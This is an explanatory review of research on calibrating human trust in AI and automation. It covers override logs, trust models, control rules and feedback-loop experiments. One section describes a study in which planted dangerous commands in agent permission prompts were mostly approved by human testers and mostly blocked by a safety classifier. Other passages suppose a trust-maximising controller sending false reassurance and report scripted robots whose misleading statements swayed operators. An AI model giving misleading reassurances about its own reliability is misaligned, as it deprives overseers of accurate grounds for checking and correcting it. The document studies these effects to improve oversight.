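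**Later outcomes** can show whether a decision did harm. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 review, describes a study that counted actual and potential harm from drugs after overrides. There were 16.5 such events per 100 overrides that experts judged inappropriate and 2.74 per 100 that they judged appropriate. The experts' judgements therefore helped predict harm, but most inappropriate overrides had no recorded consequence. When a doctor cancels an order, nobody learns whether the drug would have been harmful.

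Outcome data can take a lot of work to prepare. Schneider and colleagues had to find the 43 tables they needed among 20,764 in the hospital's database. Recorded deaths always matched the patients' charts, but recorded episodes of dangerous heart rhythms matched in only 42% of cases, partly because the database didn't separate new events from a patient's medical history. The dates of nonfatal events matched in 36% of cases. An analyst using the raw data could easily blame an override for something that had happened before it. To improve the data, the researchers had to link them to a national database in which professional coders record diagnoses.

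**Time per decision** is easy to collect because most logs already include timestamps. A very short time can show that the user didn't really check. If a command takes five seconds to read, someone who approves it after one second hasn't read it. A longer time is little evidence of a check, since the user may have been answering the phone. People also get faster as they become more skilled. In the docking experiment, decision time was a poor guide to trust.

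Decision times separate fatigue from over-trust better if analysts track them through a shift. Fatigue should make decisions faster toward the end of the shift and lessen after a break, whereas over-trust should persist the next morning. To check whether the mix of cases has changed, analysts can compare override rates within each type of case, as with the painkiller alerts. This works only if the log records the relevant features of each case.

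### Planting known test cases

An organisation can also add cases with known answers to the queue. Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS gives as an example, inserts realistic images of fictional threats into X-ray screening at unpredictable times. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught or missed each one. The organisation can directly measure how many errors people detect without waiting for harm or asking an expert for the right answer.

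Anthropic used planted commands to compare people with auto mode, in which an automated classifier decides whether each command can run. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did nothing, because only the text on the screen had changed.)

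The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Testers approved 800 commands that the classifier blocked and rejected only six that it allowed. They caught about 17% of planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is strong evidence that a 97% approval rate is not proof of careful checking. But the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so real users may do better. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. A fair comparison also needs the rates at which people and the classifier block safe commands. Anthropic published the results to justify making auto mode the default.

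The drop in detection from 17% to 5% fits fatigue, but it also fits over-trust, because a tester who has seen 50 harmless commands has more reason to expect another one. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the quickest to approve. To separate fatigue from over-trust, researchers could give some testers a break after 50 prompts and then plant the dangerous command. Detection should recover if the testers were tired, but not if they had come to trust the agent too much.

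Planted cases take up operators' time, and someone has to remove them before they cause trouble, such as a false container code at the port sending a real truck to the wrong place. The results can also be misleading if the cases look different from real errors or if operators learn when to expect them. Immediate feedback keeps screeners alert, but it also changes the behaviour that the test measures.

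The number of planted cases is a compromise too. If the clerk caught 14 of 20 planted errors, her estimated detection rate would be 70%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. More cases would give a more precise estimate, but where real faults are rare, she would soon be looking mainly for planted errors. The method is therefore better suited to auditing a whole team than to following one operator's trust from minute to minute.

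### Evaluating teams from interaction traces

*From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) proposes using logs more systematically, by evaluating people and AI systems together from traces of their work. A full trace of one case contains the correct answer, the person's first decision, the AI's answer, the person's final decision, the time of each step and, where available, the person's confidence.

Lee sorts the resulting metrics into four families:

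- Outcome metrics compare the team's accuracy with that of the person alone and the AI alone. They also count avoidable errors, where the person or the AI was right at first but the final decision was wrong.
- Reliance metrics include how often people accept wrong answers, how often they change a correct decision to a wrong one, and how long they take to confirm or override the AI's answer.
- Safety metrics include narrowly avoided errors in high-risk cases, decisions that someone later reversed, and cases that people should have referred to a superior but didn't.
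- Learning metrics track whether these patterns improve, last between sessions and carry over to new tasks or versions of the AI.

The metric closest to calibration is the reliance slope:

reliance slope = share of correct AI answers accepted − share of wrong AI answers accepted

The slope is 1 for an operator who accepts every correct answer and no wrong ones, and 0 for one who accepts correct and wrong answers equally often. In the port example, the clerk's slope was 0.89 before her override rate fell. After the fall, it would be 0.90 if the camera had improved and 0.36 if she over-trusted it, so the slope can distinguish these two explanations but the override rate can't.

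Lee treats a higher slope as better calibration, but the slope, like the over-reliance rate, depends on how well people can spot errors. An operator with well-calibrated trust who can't tell right answers from wrong ones would score 0. Two other metrics, "AI-harm" and "changed-to-wrong", belong to different families, yet their formulas count exactly the same cases. Neither formula includes the AI's answer, so a person who abandoned a correct decision for an unrelated reason would be counted as harmed by the AI.

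Lee's framework needs the person's first decision and the correct answer, and both can be hard to get. Drug alerts provide a first decision, because the doctor orders the drug before the warning appears, but hospitals rarely know the correct answer at the time. At the port, the clerk would have to read every code herself before seeing the camera's answer, which would remove most of the reason for having a camera. Where correct answers arrive late, Lee suggests checking a sample or using substitutes such as how often the person and the AI disagree. But a disagreement rate has the same competing explanations as an override rate. Lee presents the framework as a starting point and hasn't tested it on data.

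Researchers can collect fuller records in a study. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four user studies of medical diagnosis. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of decisions, but the AI's influence on the quality of those decisions varied widely between tasks. It was highest for X-rays, at 0.27 on the researchers' influence index. With MRI scans, clinicians tended to stick to their first judgement, which limited how much the AI could help.

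Lee leaves self-reported trust out of the framework because people may say they distrust a system but still follow it under time pressure. The framework can therefore show that someone relies too heavily on an AI, but not that they trust it too much. A closed loop that used only these metrics would correct reliance rather than trust. Telling an operator how accurate the system is might not help if she accepts wrong answers because she has no time to check them.

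### Conditions for effective oversight

The EDPS paper examines the circumstances in which people make these decisions and doesn't interpret their legal duties. It adopts four conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024. Operators must have a way to intervene, the information they need to judge the system's decisions, real freedom to override them, and intentions that suit the role, such as wanting the decisions to be fair. An override log might show that people can intervene, but it provides little evidence about the other three conditions.

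The EDPS recommends that organisations give operators enough time for each review and train them on examples of the system's failures. It also suggests regular external audits to examine how uncritically operators follow the system and whether operators should record their own judgement before seeing its answer. When reviewers can check only a sample, they should check more of the high-risk cases and those where the system's confidence is lowest.

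More information doesn't always improve decisions. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of a machine learning system. When its recommendation was wrong, a simple, easy-to-follow explanation made their choices less accurate.

Good information and formal authority may also not be enough if the organisation rewards something else. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax records against the incomes welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices. Staff were supposed to review the notices but processed many without proper checks, partly because managers set volume targets. The EDPS also describes an experiment in which 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals were no more likely to follow a fair AI system's recommendations than an unfair one's. They tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A second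 reviewer with the same employer and the same targets might approve the same bad decisions.

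## Models of changing trust and of its control

Override logs and sensor recordings provide only scattered evidence about an operator's trust. To act on that evidence, a system needs a model of how trust changes between observations and a rule for choosing a response.

### Trust with a memory

Lee and Moray published an early model of changing trust in 1992. Their participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each one. A simple regression could predict a rating from the plant's efficiency and any fault on the same trial, but it had no memory, so a fault left no trace by the next trial. The 1992 model, as Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues set it out, carries part of the past forward:

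trust now = φ₁ × trust last trial + A₁ × (performance now + φ₂ × performance last trial) + A₂ × (fault now + φ₃ × fault last trial) + noise

A₁ and A₂ set how strongly performance and faults affect trust, and the φs set how much of the past carries over. Suppose φ₁ is 0.8, φ₃ is zero and a fault lowers trust by 2 points. If nothing else changes, trust is 2 points lower on the trial with the fault than it would have been without it, and 1.6, 1.28 and 1.02 points lower on the next three trials, so about half the loss remains. The dissertation *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* found this kind of pattern in a simulated pasteurisation plant, where the effects of both brief and continuous faults spread over several trials.

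The dissertation also fitted a time-series model to predict how much operators used the plant's three automatic controllers. Trust, self-confidence and individual biases together accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance, a much closer fit than most override experiments have found between trust and behaviour. Because the biases capture steady differences between people, these figures don't measure how well a change in one operator's trust predicts a change in her behaviour.

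Gao and Lee's model, in which an operator prefers automation when her trust in it exceeds her self-confidence, has a simpler rule for updating trust:

new trust = (1 − *s*) × old trust + *s* × the automation's capability as the operator now sees it + noise

The same rule updates self-confidence. It can explain how a small difference in trust between two similar operators grows. Suppose an automatic pump controller handles 90% of disturbances correctly. Two operators each think they would handle 80% by hand, and they learn about the controller only while it is running. The first expects it to handle 82%, so she leaves it on. With *s* at 0.1, she expects 87% after ten periods. The second expects 78%, so he switches it off and learns nothing more about it. His estimate stays at 78%, and the difference between the two operators grows from four percentage points to nine.

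Even an operator who sees everything the machine does may never become calibrated. In an early model by Akash and others, trust moves toward the latest experience, toward a weighted average of past trust, and toward a fixed personal bias. If experience stays at 0.9, the bias is 0.5 and experience has three times the weight of the bias, trust settles at 0.8 rather than 0.9. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues point out that this model needs a measurement of current trust to predict future trust, so it can't estimate trust from behaviour alone.

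### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, reduce an operator's history to two running counts, one of good experiences and one of bad:

trust = good count ÷ (good count + bad count)

The counts define a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1, and the formula gives its average. Larger counts make the curve narrower, so its width indicates how certain the model's estimate is.

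Suppose an operator starts with counts of 6 and 2, which puts trust at 0.75. Each success adds 1 to the first count and each failure adds 3 to the second. After five successes and one failure, the counts are 11 and 5, and trust has fallen to 11/16, or 0.69. Four more successes, for a total of nine, would offset the failure and return trust to 0.75.

The unequal weights reflect experiments in which failures usually changed trust more than successes did, a pattern that most people in Guo and Yang's data also showed. But part of the asymmetry comes from the formula itself. Even with equal weights of 1, a success would raise trust from 0.75 to 0.78, while a failure would lower it to 0.67.

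Over a long run, trust in this model settles at

*r* × *w*ₛ ÷ (*r* × *w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) × *w*_f)

where *r* is the machine's reliability and *w*ₛ and *w*_f are the weights of a success and a failure. With weights of 1 and 3, trust in a machine that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.75. The machine would have to be right 96% of the time for trust to settle at 0.90. A loop that compared 0.75 with 90% would find under-trust forever and keep trying to raise trust. The operator may really under-trust the machine, or she may just not use the rating scale as a percentage, and the model can't distinguish the two.

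Trust stabilises in this model because each new event matters less as the counts grow. After 90 successes and 10 failures, the counts are 96 and 32, and another failure lowers trust by less than 0.02. The same failure on the first task would have lowered it by 0.20. If it then rains and the machine gets only 20 of the next 30 tasks right, the experienced operator's trust falls from 0.75 to 0.65, while a newcomer who also started at 0.75 would fall to 0.45.

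The order of events makes no difference either, so a failure on the first morning has the same effect as one a minute ago. Weighting old and recent events equally does the least harm when the machine's ability stays constant, as Guo and Yang assume. Shrinking both counts slightly before each update would gradually reduce the weight of old events.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people in an earlier experiment. Participants had controlled four simulated drones with a joystick while checking the drones' images for threats. The drones' threat alerts were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants had rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict each person's trust, the model used typical starting counts and weights learned from the other 38 people, along with that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its average error was 0.072 on a scale from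 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for OPTIMo, a later model by Xu and Dudek.

The comparison put OPTIMo at a disadvantage because Guo and Yang gave all three models only the drones' performance history, and OPTIMo was built to use the person's interventions as well. They also didn't compare their model with the simplest alternative, repeating each person's last rating until the next one arrives, which might do well for people whose trust hardly changes. Their model reduces the number of questions an operator has to answer, but its error rose from 0.059 with a rating every second trial to 0.085 with one every 25 trials.

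Some people didn't follow the pattern. Guo and Yang call the people who followed it "Bayesian decision makers", those whose trust swung widely "oscillators", and those whose trust stayed very low "disbelievers". They formed the groups partly by how well the model fitted each person, so the "Bayesian" label is not independent evidence that anyone reasons that way.

*TIP* (2023) extends the counts to teams, in which people also learn about a robot from one another. An operator's counts change when a colleague reports a different level of trust from her own, even if she has seen nothing new herself. The model assumes that colleagues report their trust truthfully and as a single number. At the port, the model might help explain why a clerk distrusts the camera on her first wet night.

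### Learning from one override

Guo and Yang's model adjusts to an individual only when she gives a rating. Overrides can serve instead if the designer knows how often people override at each level of trust. Suppose the system believes that the clerk's trust is high with probability 0.7. Clerks with high trust override 10% of readings and clerks with low trust override 40%. She then overrides one. Bayes' rule gives

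probability of high trust = (0.7 × 0.1) ÷ (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.07 ÷ 0.19 = 0.37

A second override would lower the probability to 0.13. If she had accepted the first reading instead, the probability would have risen only to 0.78, because acceptances are common at both levels of trust.

The result depends heavily on the two override rates. If the camera has made an obvious error, perhaps 90% of clerks with high trust and 95% of those with low trust would correct it. An override would then lower the probability of high trust only from 0.70 to 0.69. An estimator that used the 10% and 40% rates for every reading would lower it too much when a clerk corrected an obvious error. The rates could also change with the length of the queue.

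### State-space models

Trust can change between observations, so the estimator also needs a prediction step. Suppose that between two readings, high trust has a 5% chance of turning low and low trust has a 10% chance of turning high. The 0.37 probability of high trust then becomes 0.37 × 0.95 + 0.63 × 0.10, or 0.41, before the clerk does anything else. A state-space model alternates between predicting how trust has changed and correcting that prediction with new evidence.

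When trust is continuous, the correction depends on how precise each source is. Suppose the model predicts trust of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.10, and a gaze measure gives 0.60 with a standard error of 0.20. Each source's weight is proportional to one over its squared standard error, so the prediction has four times the weight of the gaze measure. The combined estimate is 0.76, with a standard error of 0.09. If the gaze camera then fails, a working system could keep the estimate at 0.76 and increase its standard error. If trust typically drifts by 0.05 per step, the standard error would reach 0.13 after four steps without data.

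OPTIMo combines several kinds of evidence in this way to estimate a person's trust in a robot that they supervise and occasionally take over from. The model predicts trust from its previous level, the robot's current performance and any recent change in that performance. It then corrects the prediction according to whether the person intervened, allowing for changes of task, and uses trust ratings when they are available. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues report that it accurately predicted people's behaviour in a simulated experiment, but neither the model nor the experiment took risk into account. The EEG models from Davis have the same structure but use brain rhythms instead of interventions.

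A model whose only hidden variable is trust may predict operators' actions badly. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, asked 400 people whether to let a simulated drone choose where to go or give up points to control it themselves. Participants first watched the drone search for targets, then decided whether to let it map terrain or fight fires. Overall trust did not fully determine their decisions, which also depended on whether they thought the drone was capable of the task and had the right aim, such as taking risks to find more targets. Two operators who both rate their trust at 0.6 might therefore respond to different corrections, because one doubts the machine's ability and the other doubts its priorities.

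### From an estimate to an action

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds actions and a reward to a state-space model. "Partially observable" means the controller cannot measure the operator's state directly. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built a model of operator trust for a simulated search of buildings that might contain gunmen. Before each search, a robot recommended light or heavy armour. A search took 7 seconds in heavy armour. In light armour it took 3 seconds, plus 20 seconds for an injury if gunmen were present. The robot could show its recommendation alone, with a bar showing its sensor reading, or with both the bar and seven thermal images from inside the building.

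| Part of the POMDP | In the building search |
|---|---|
| States | Trust (low or high) and workload (low or high), both hidden |
| Actions | The robot's recommendation, whether its last one was right, and how much information it shows |
| Observations | Whether the participant follows the recommendation, and her response time |
| Transition probabilities | The chance that trust or workload changes after each action |
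| Reward | Minus the seconds lost |

The controller can choose only one of the three parts of an action: how much information to show. It estimates the probabilities of the hidden states, updates them after each decision and chooses the display with the highest expected reward, including the effect on later decisions. A display that adds two seconds now may be worthwhile if it prevents an injury three buildings later.

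Akash and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 196 online participants, who each searched 15 buildings with each display. The robot was right 70% of the time. In most situations, the thermal images were the display most likely to turn high trust into low trust, presumably because people could see the robot's mistakes. They were also the most likely to keep a participant's workload high. More information was therefore not always better, and the best display depended on the participant's state and the recommendation. (The trials of the resulting controllers on people belong with the other working loops.)

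The fitted trust state is close to a record of compliance. In the low-trust state participants rejected 99.71% of recommendations, and in the high-trust state they accepted 97.87%. Starting from a 0.7 probability of high trust, one rejection would lower the estimate to 0.05, compared with 0.37 for the clerk. Akash and colleagues also assumed that trust affects only compliance and workload affects only response time. This makes the model much easier to fit, but it rules out the possibility, suggested by the military aviators' use of automation, that busy people follow advice because they have no time to check it.

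### Calibration, performance or more trust

The controller acts to maximise its reward, and the reward in the building search does not favour calibrated trust. Gunmen were present in half the buildings, so when the robot recommended light armour there was still a 30% chance of meeting them. For someone with no other information, following that advice takes 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, while wearing heavy armour takes 7. When the robot recommended heavy armour, following the advice takes 7 seconds and rejecting it takes 17 on average. The reward therefore favours distrust of recommendations for light armour and trust in recommendations for heavy armour, although the robot was equally accurate in both.

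Given these costs, following the heavy-armour recommendations was the right choice, though Akash and colleagues describe the strong tendency to trust them as over-trust. They also calculate the reward as if a participant's rejections were unrelated to whether the robot was wrong. If the thermal images helped participants reject mistaken recommendations, this part of the reward would not reflect the benefit.

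The same conflict could arise at the port. The clerk expects 90% of the camera's readings to be right, but rain has cut the true figure to 67%, and checking the readings saves time when fewer than about 83% are right. Suppose the system can send one of three messages. Their effects, listed below, are invented for this example.

| Message | Accuracy the clerk then expects | Gap | Minutes lost per 100 containers |
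|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | +0.23 | 66 |
| "Today's accuracy is 67%" | 67% | 0 | 33 |
| "Camera unreliable in rain" | 50% | −0.17 | 33 |
| "Camera working normally" | 95% | +0.28 | 66 |

A controller that minimises the gap would show the clerk the accuracy figure. One that minimises lost time would rate the figure and the blunt warning equally, because she checks everything after seeing either one. If the warning were a second quicker to read, this controller would send it and leave her under-trusting the camera. A controller that maximises trust would send the false reassurance.

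*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically why the level of trust that gives the best results can differ from the level the AI's evidence deserves. If a worker and an AI have read the same clue, a worker who treats the two opinions as independent counts that clue twice. In the model, trust is the weight the worker gives the AI's evidence, and a weight of 1 is correct for a worker who allows for this overlap.

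Suppose a worker has twice as much evidence as the AI, including four-fifths of the AI's evidence, but ignores the overlap. The model's formulas give her an accuracy of 84.1% when she works alone. Giving the AI's evidence its full weight lowers this to 83.9%, while giving it a third of that weight raises it to 84.5%, because her under-trust partly offsets her double counting. A loop that raised her trust to 1 would therefore make her slightly less accurate. The remedy is an AI that gives her evidence she doesn't already have.

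The differences in this example are small, and the opposite problem, giving the AI too little weight, mattered more in the data Kong and colleagues examined. They fitted the model to data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from a language model. Participants gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have. Correcting this would have raised accuracy by about 2.6 points with the stronger model, GPT-4o, and hardly at all with the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Kong and colleagues simulated these gains with a decision rule and did not measure them in people whose trust had been changed.

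High trust can also accompany bad results. In Kalluri (2026), *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, the scenario with an unreliable robot produced the highest trust, 73.2, although only 33.4% of its tasks succeeded. The scenario with the lowest trust, 38.2, had the highest productivity. No people took part, and the simulation matched published findings for only four of eight influences on trust. It also failed to make trust fall faster than it rises, which may help explain why trust stayed high around a robot that usually failed. Maximising trust is therefore a poor objective within the model, but the simulation does not establish how often real teams behave this way.

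*Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams* (Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues, 2024) adds operator satisfaction and risk reduction to the possible goals, and notes that these and performance may conflict. It considers machines that also estimate how far to trust the person and take over tasks the person can't or doesn't want to do. Such a controller could improve performance by taking work away from an operator whose trust is badly calibrated, without correcting that trust.

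### The contextual-bandit method

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines without knowing their average payouts. In a contextual bandit, he also sees information about which machine is likely to pay best this time. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) uses this idea to advise a team when to trust each member's answer. Each possible answer corresponds to a slot machine, and the context is the facts of the case and the opinions that the person, the AI and the team have already given.

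An algorithm estimates which answer will earn the largest reward. One of the three they tried, called LinUCB, gives each answer a score:

score = predicted reward + an allowance for uncertainty

The allowance makes the algorithm sometimes try answers it has little data on. It chooses the answer with the highest score, then labels every opinion that matches that answer as one to trust and the rest as ones to distrust. Once the outcome is known, it updates its predictions.

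Henrique and Santos measure miscalibration by regret, the total reward the team could have earned with perfect answers minus what it earned. Regret therefore includes unavoidable losses, so even a well-calibrated team will look badly calibrated if its cases are impossible. The researchers use reliance as a stand-in for trust and say they are not trying to uncover people's states of mind.

They tested the method on records of three past experiments. In one, people predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again. In another, people estimated the risk that released defendants would break the terms of their release. In the third, 21 endoscopists diagnosed bowel lesions. The figures below, calculated from the published totals, are percentages of correct answers for dating and lesions, and average points out of 100 for defendants.

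| Data | Team | AI alone | Best algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed dating (high-agreement group) | 64.0 | 70.0 | 94.3 |
| Defendants (AI advice shown after a first estimate) | 57.8 | 60.3 | 67.7 |
| Bowel lesions | 84.7 | 86.6 | 95.6 |

A different algorithm did best on each dataset, and choosing the best one after seeing the results makes the method look more accurate than it is. The decision tree that did best on the defendant data was right only 40% of the time on the speed-dating data. Repeated lesions may also have raised accuracy on the lesion data, which had 8,619 diagnoses of only 504 lesions, or about 17 per lesion. The researchers shuffled the records, so an algorithm that could recognise a lesion from its contextual details would often have learned the answer already. Testing on lesions that were not in the training data would show whether repetition helped.

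The defendant results again depended heavily on the reward. The true outcome was either 0% or 100%, and an answer lost one point for each percentage point of error. For a defendant with a 30% chance of breaking the terms, an honest answer of 30% earns 58 points on average, but an answer of 0% earns 70. The decision tree earned exactly the same total in all 100 random orderings of the data, as it would have if it had called every defendant risk-free. A team of well-calibrated people would have had more regret than the tree.

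The bandit method also assumes that each decision doesn't affect the next state, so it can't plan around lasting effects on the operator. A POMDP can represent these effects, such as a warning that changes trust for the next hour. The bandit method needs immediate, accurate outcomes, but Henrique and Santos acknowledge that real outcomes may be late, noisy or missing. They have not yet shown the labels to decision-makers, who would have to calibrate their trust in the labels as well as in the original machine.

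### False alarms

A simpler controller uses a tolerance band for the calibration gap instead of a reward, and the band should be narrower for riskier work. When the gap falls outside the band, the test bed in *CRiDiT* (2026) displays a warning and sends a prompt to the language model the person is using.

Many of a controller's interventions may be mistakes, whatever its design. Suppose an operator's trust is miscalibrated in 100 of 1,000 checks. A detector with 80% sensitivity flags 80 of those 100. If its specificity is also 80%, it wrongly flags 20% of the 900 checks when trust is well calibrated, which adds 180 false alarms. If the controller intervenes at every flag, only 80 of its 260 interventions, or about 31%, are warranted.

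If the other 180 warnings are persuasive, they push well-calibrated operators into over-trust or under-trust. If they aren't, operators will learn to ignore them, as the clerk learned to ignore the seal alarms. The 80% figures are also optimistic, since the driving model identified only about 31% of low-trust ratings.

The system could wait for two positive checks in a row before it intervenes. If the detector's errors were independent, 64% of interventions would then be warranted, but the system would miss 36% of real cases instead of 20%. The errors probably aren't independent, because a detector that misclassifies a tense operator as distrustful will usually do so again 30 seconds later.

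### Delay and over-correction

Waiting for more evidence also makes the system more prone to overcorrect, because it acts on an older estimate of trust. Suppose an operator's trust is 0.20 too high, and the system always corrects the whole estimated gap, but its estimate is one round out of date. The first correction removes the gap. The old estimate still shows it, so the system corrects again and pushes trust 0.20 too low. The system then does nothing for one round and makes two upward corrections, which leave trust 0.20 too high again. This cycle would repeat indefinitely, even though the first correction might have been enough.

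If the system corrected only a quarter of the estimated gap each time, the gap would shrink to about 0.02 after five rounds without overshooting. Real operators don't respond this predictably, so the system also needs to wait long enough after each message to see its effect. This wait can be long because a sensing model may need 25 or 45 seconds of data for each estimate, and an operator who rarely intervenes provides behavioural evidence even less often.

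A failure lowers trust more than a success raises it, so lowering trust too far is harder to reverse than raising it too far. If a warning has the same effect as a failure in the worked example, one unnecessary warning takes nine successes to undo. A designer might therefore use smaller steps to lower trust than to raise it, except where a missed error could hurt someone.

### Estimating the machine's trustworthiness

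The calibration gap also depends on the machine's estimate of its own trustworthiness, which can be made by counting past results. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe a decision aid by van Maanen and others that kept one beta distribution for its own success rate and another for the operator's, and updated both after each trial with feedback. The aid was meant to use these distributions to select which of the two to rely on.

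A long record gives a precise estimate of accuracy but is slow to reflect change. If the camera has read 930 of 1,000 codes correctly in dry weather and then reads 67 of 100 correctly in the rain, its overall accuracy is still 90.6%. A record of the last 30 readings would reflect the change sooner but be much less precise. Either way, someone has to find out which readings were right. If the clerk's corrections are used for this, every error she misses counts as a success, so the estimate of the camera's accuracy is most inflated when she over-trusts it.

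Machine self-assessment on each case is faster, because many systems attach a confidence score to every output. Designers can adjust the scores against known answers so that about 95% of the outputs scored at 95% are correct. That adjustment holds for cases like those they checked. If a shipping line introduces containers with a new style of lettering, a camera that reads container codes might still report 95% confidence but read only 60% of the new codes correctly. Its past data doesn't show how its scores relate to accuracy on this lettering. Self-assessment is therefore weakest on unfamiliar cases, where operators need it most.

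The clerk may notice the problem first. If she now expects 60%, her trust is correct, but the loop calculates a gap of 0.60 − 0.95 = −0.35. It classifies this as under-trust and displays a message that the camera is reliable. A loop with a poor estimate of the machine's trustworthiness can therefore be worse than no loop, because its messages can lead an alert operator to abandon a correct judgement.

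Operators may also correct confidence scores themselves. *Learning to Trust* (2026) models this with two quantities, a person's baseline trust in an AI and how strongly she responds to its stated confidence. Both change from trial to trial as she sees the AI's errors. An operator who has learned that the system is right about 80% of the time when it reports 95% no longer needs the score adjusted. If an update makes the system report 80% instead, she may discount that figure too and expect 65%, until she learns what the new scores mean.

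A separate detector could flag cases that look unlike the training data. A flag would show that the confidence score is doubtful, but it wouldn't give the true accuracy, so the system still couldn't calculate the gap. On flagged cases, the loop could stop sending reassurances and tell the clerk that the camera's accuracy is unknown.

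## Experiments with working feedback loops

Few research teams have tested the whole loop on people, in which the system estimates trust or reliance, acts on that estimate, and then estimates again. Most attempts to calibrate trust give every operator the same kind of information throughout. About 52% of the 65 papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed tried to make the system more transparent, often with explanations or confidence scores. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) found very little earlier work on detecting and correcting miscalibrated trust. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) still knew of very few methods for deciding when an operator needs a cue when they wrote *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*.

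*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveys 96 papers and lists static versus adaptive as one of four ways calibration methods differ. The survey found online and laboratory studies but no field studies.

A system can be called adaptive without having a feedback loop. Mehrotra and colleagues describe adaptive explanations, by Bansal and others, that appear only when the AI is confident in its prediction. They say this system adjusts to the user, but the trigger they describe is the AI's confidence, so an operator who trusts the AI too much and one who trusts it too little could see the same screen.

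### Warnings triggered by over-reliance

Okamura and Yamada asked people to inspect a road for potholes with a simulated drone. At each checkpoint, participants could let the drone inspect the road or look at the photograph themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time until a thunderstorm began after the sixth checkpoint, when its accuracy dropped to 50%. An indicator in the corner of the screen showed the drone's reliability throughout. The researchers told participants that manual inspection was about 75% accurate. Participants who inspected manually during the storm were right 85% to 90% of the time.

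The researchers inferred trust from participants' choices instead of asking how much they trusted the drone. They assumed that a participant who chose automatic inspection expected the drone to do better than she would, and they counted the choice as over-trust if she was in fact more accurate. During the storm, the system displayed a warning when a participant chose automatic inspection at the current checkpoint and at least one of the previous two.

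This rule requires knowing whether the person or the machine is more accurate. In the experiment, the researchers controlled the weather and supplied this information themselves, so they tested the warnings but not the system's ability to detect that the drone had become unreliable.

Participants were randomly assigned to one of four trust calibration cues or to none. The cues were a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, and a speech balloon with the words "This choice might not be a good idea." The table gives results for checkpoints 1 to 6 (good weather) and 10 to 15 (storm).

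| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct results, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |

All four groups with cues did significantly more manual inspections in the storm than before it, and the control group did not. In direct comparisons between groups, however, only the written message produced significantly more manual inspection than no cue. The group that received the written message was also significantly better at telling damaged road from sound road. Its 12-point advantage in accuracy over the control group is less certain, because accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups.

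Time pressure may account for some of the reliance on the drone. The researchers estimated that reaching each checkpoint took 10 seconds, inspecting it automatically took 10 and inspecting it manually took 15. Inspecting all 22 required checkpoints manually would have taken 550 seconds, but the limit was 510. Participants had time for about 14 manual inspections if they did the rest automatically, so time pressure could explain a few automatic inspections during the storm, but not a rate of 78%.

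The written message may have worked because it told people what to do. It was the only cue that referred to the participant's choice, and someone could obey it without trusting the drone any less. Letting the storm pass would have helped to show whether participants had recalibrated their trust or merely learned to avoid the button. Those who had recalibrated should have gone back to automatic inspection as the indicator recovered, while the others might not have.

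The results also come from only 116 of the 194 participants, because the other 78 flew the drone off course and ran out of time. This left groups ranging from 18 to 29 people, so different kinds of people may have dropped out of each.

The detection rule compares only accuracy, which would be a problem at the port. The clerk always gets a code right when she checks it, so the rule would count every reading she accepted as over-trust, even on dry days when checking wastes time. Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying the operator's accuracy by a weight that reflects her reasons for preferring one method. With a weight of 0.83, the rule would flag the clerk only when the camera's accuracy fell below her break-even point of about 83%.

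### Cues that mislead

A persuasive cue is useful only if the system sends it to the right person at the right time. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2021) shows what can happen when cues follow a fixed schedule, with no estimate of trust. After each of ten rounds of an online search-and-rescue game, participants decided whether to add a robot's findings to the team's score without seeing that round's findings. One version of the robot gained points in every round and another lost points in every round.

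After the third round, the successful robot announced, "I am not going to be able to accurately identify targets next round." The number of participants who accepted its findings fell from 23 to 13, although it kept gaining points. The failing robot apologised and promised to do better, and the number who accepted its findings rose from 10 to 18, although it kept losing points.

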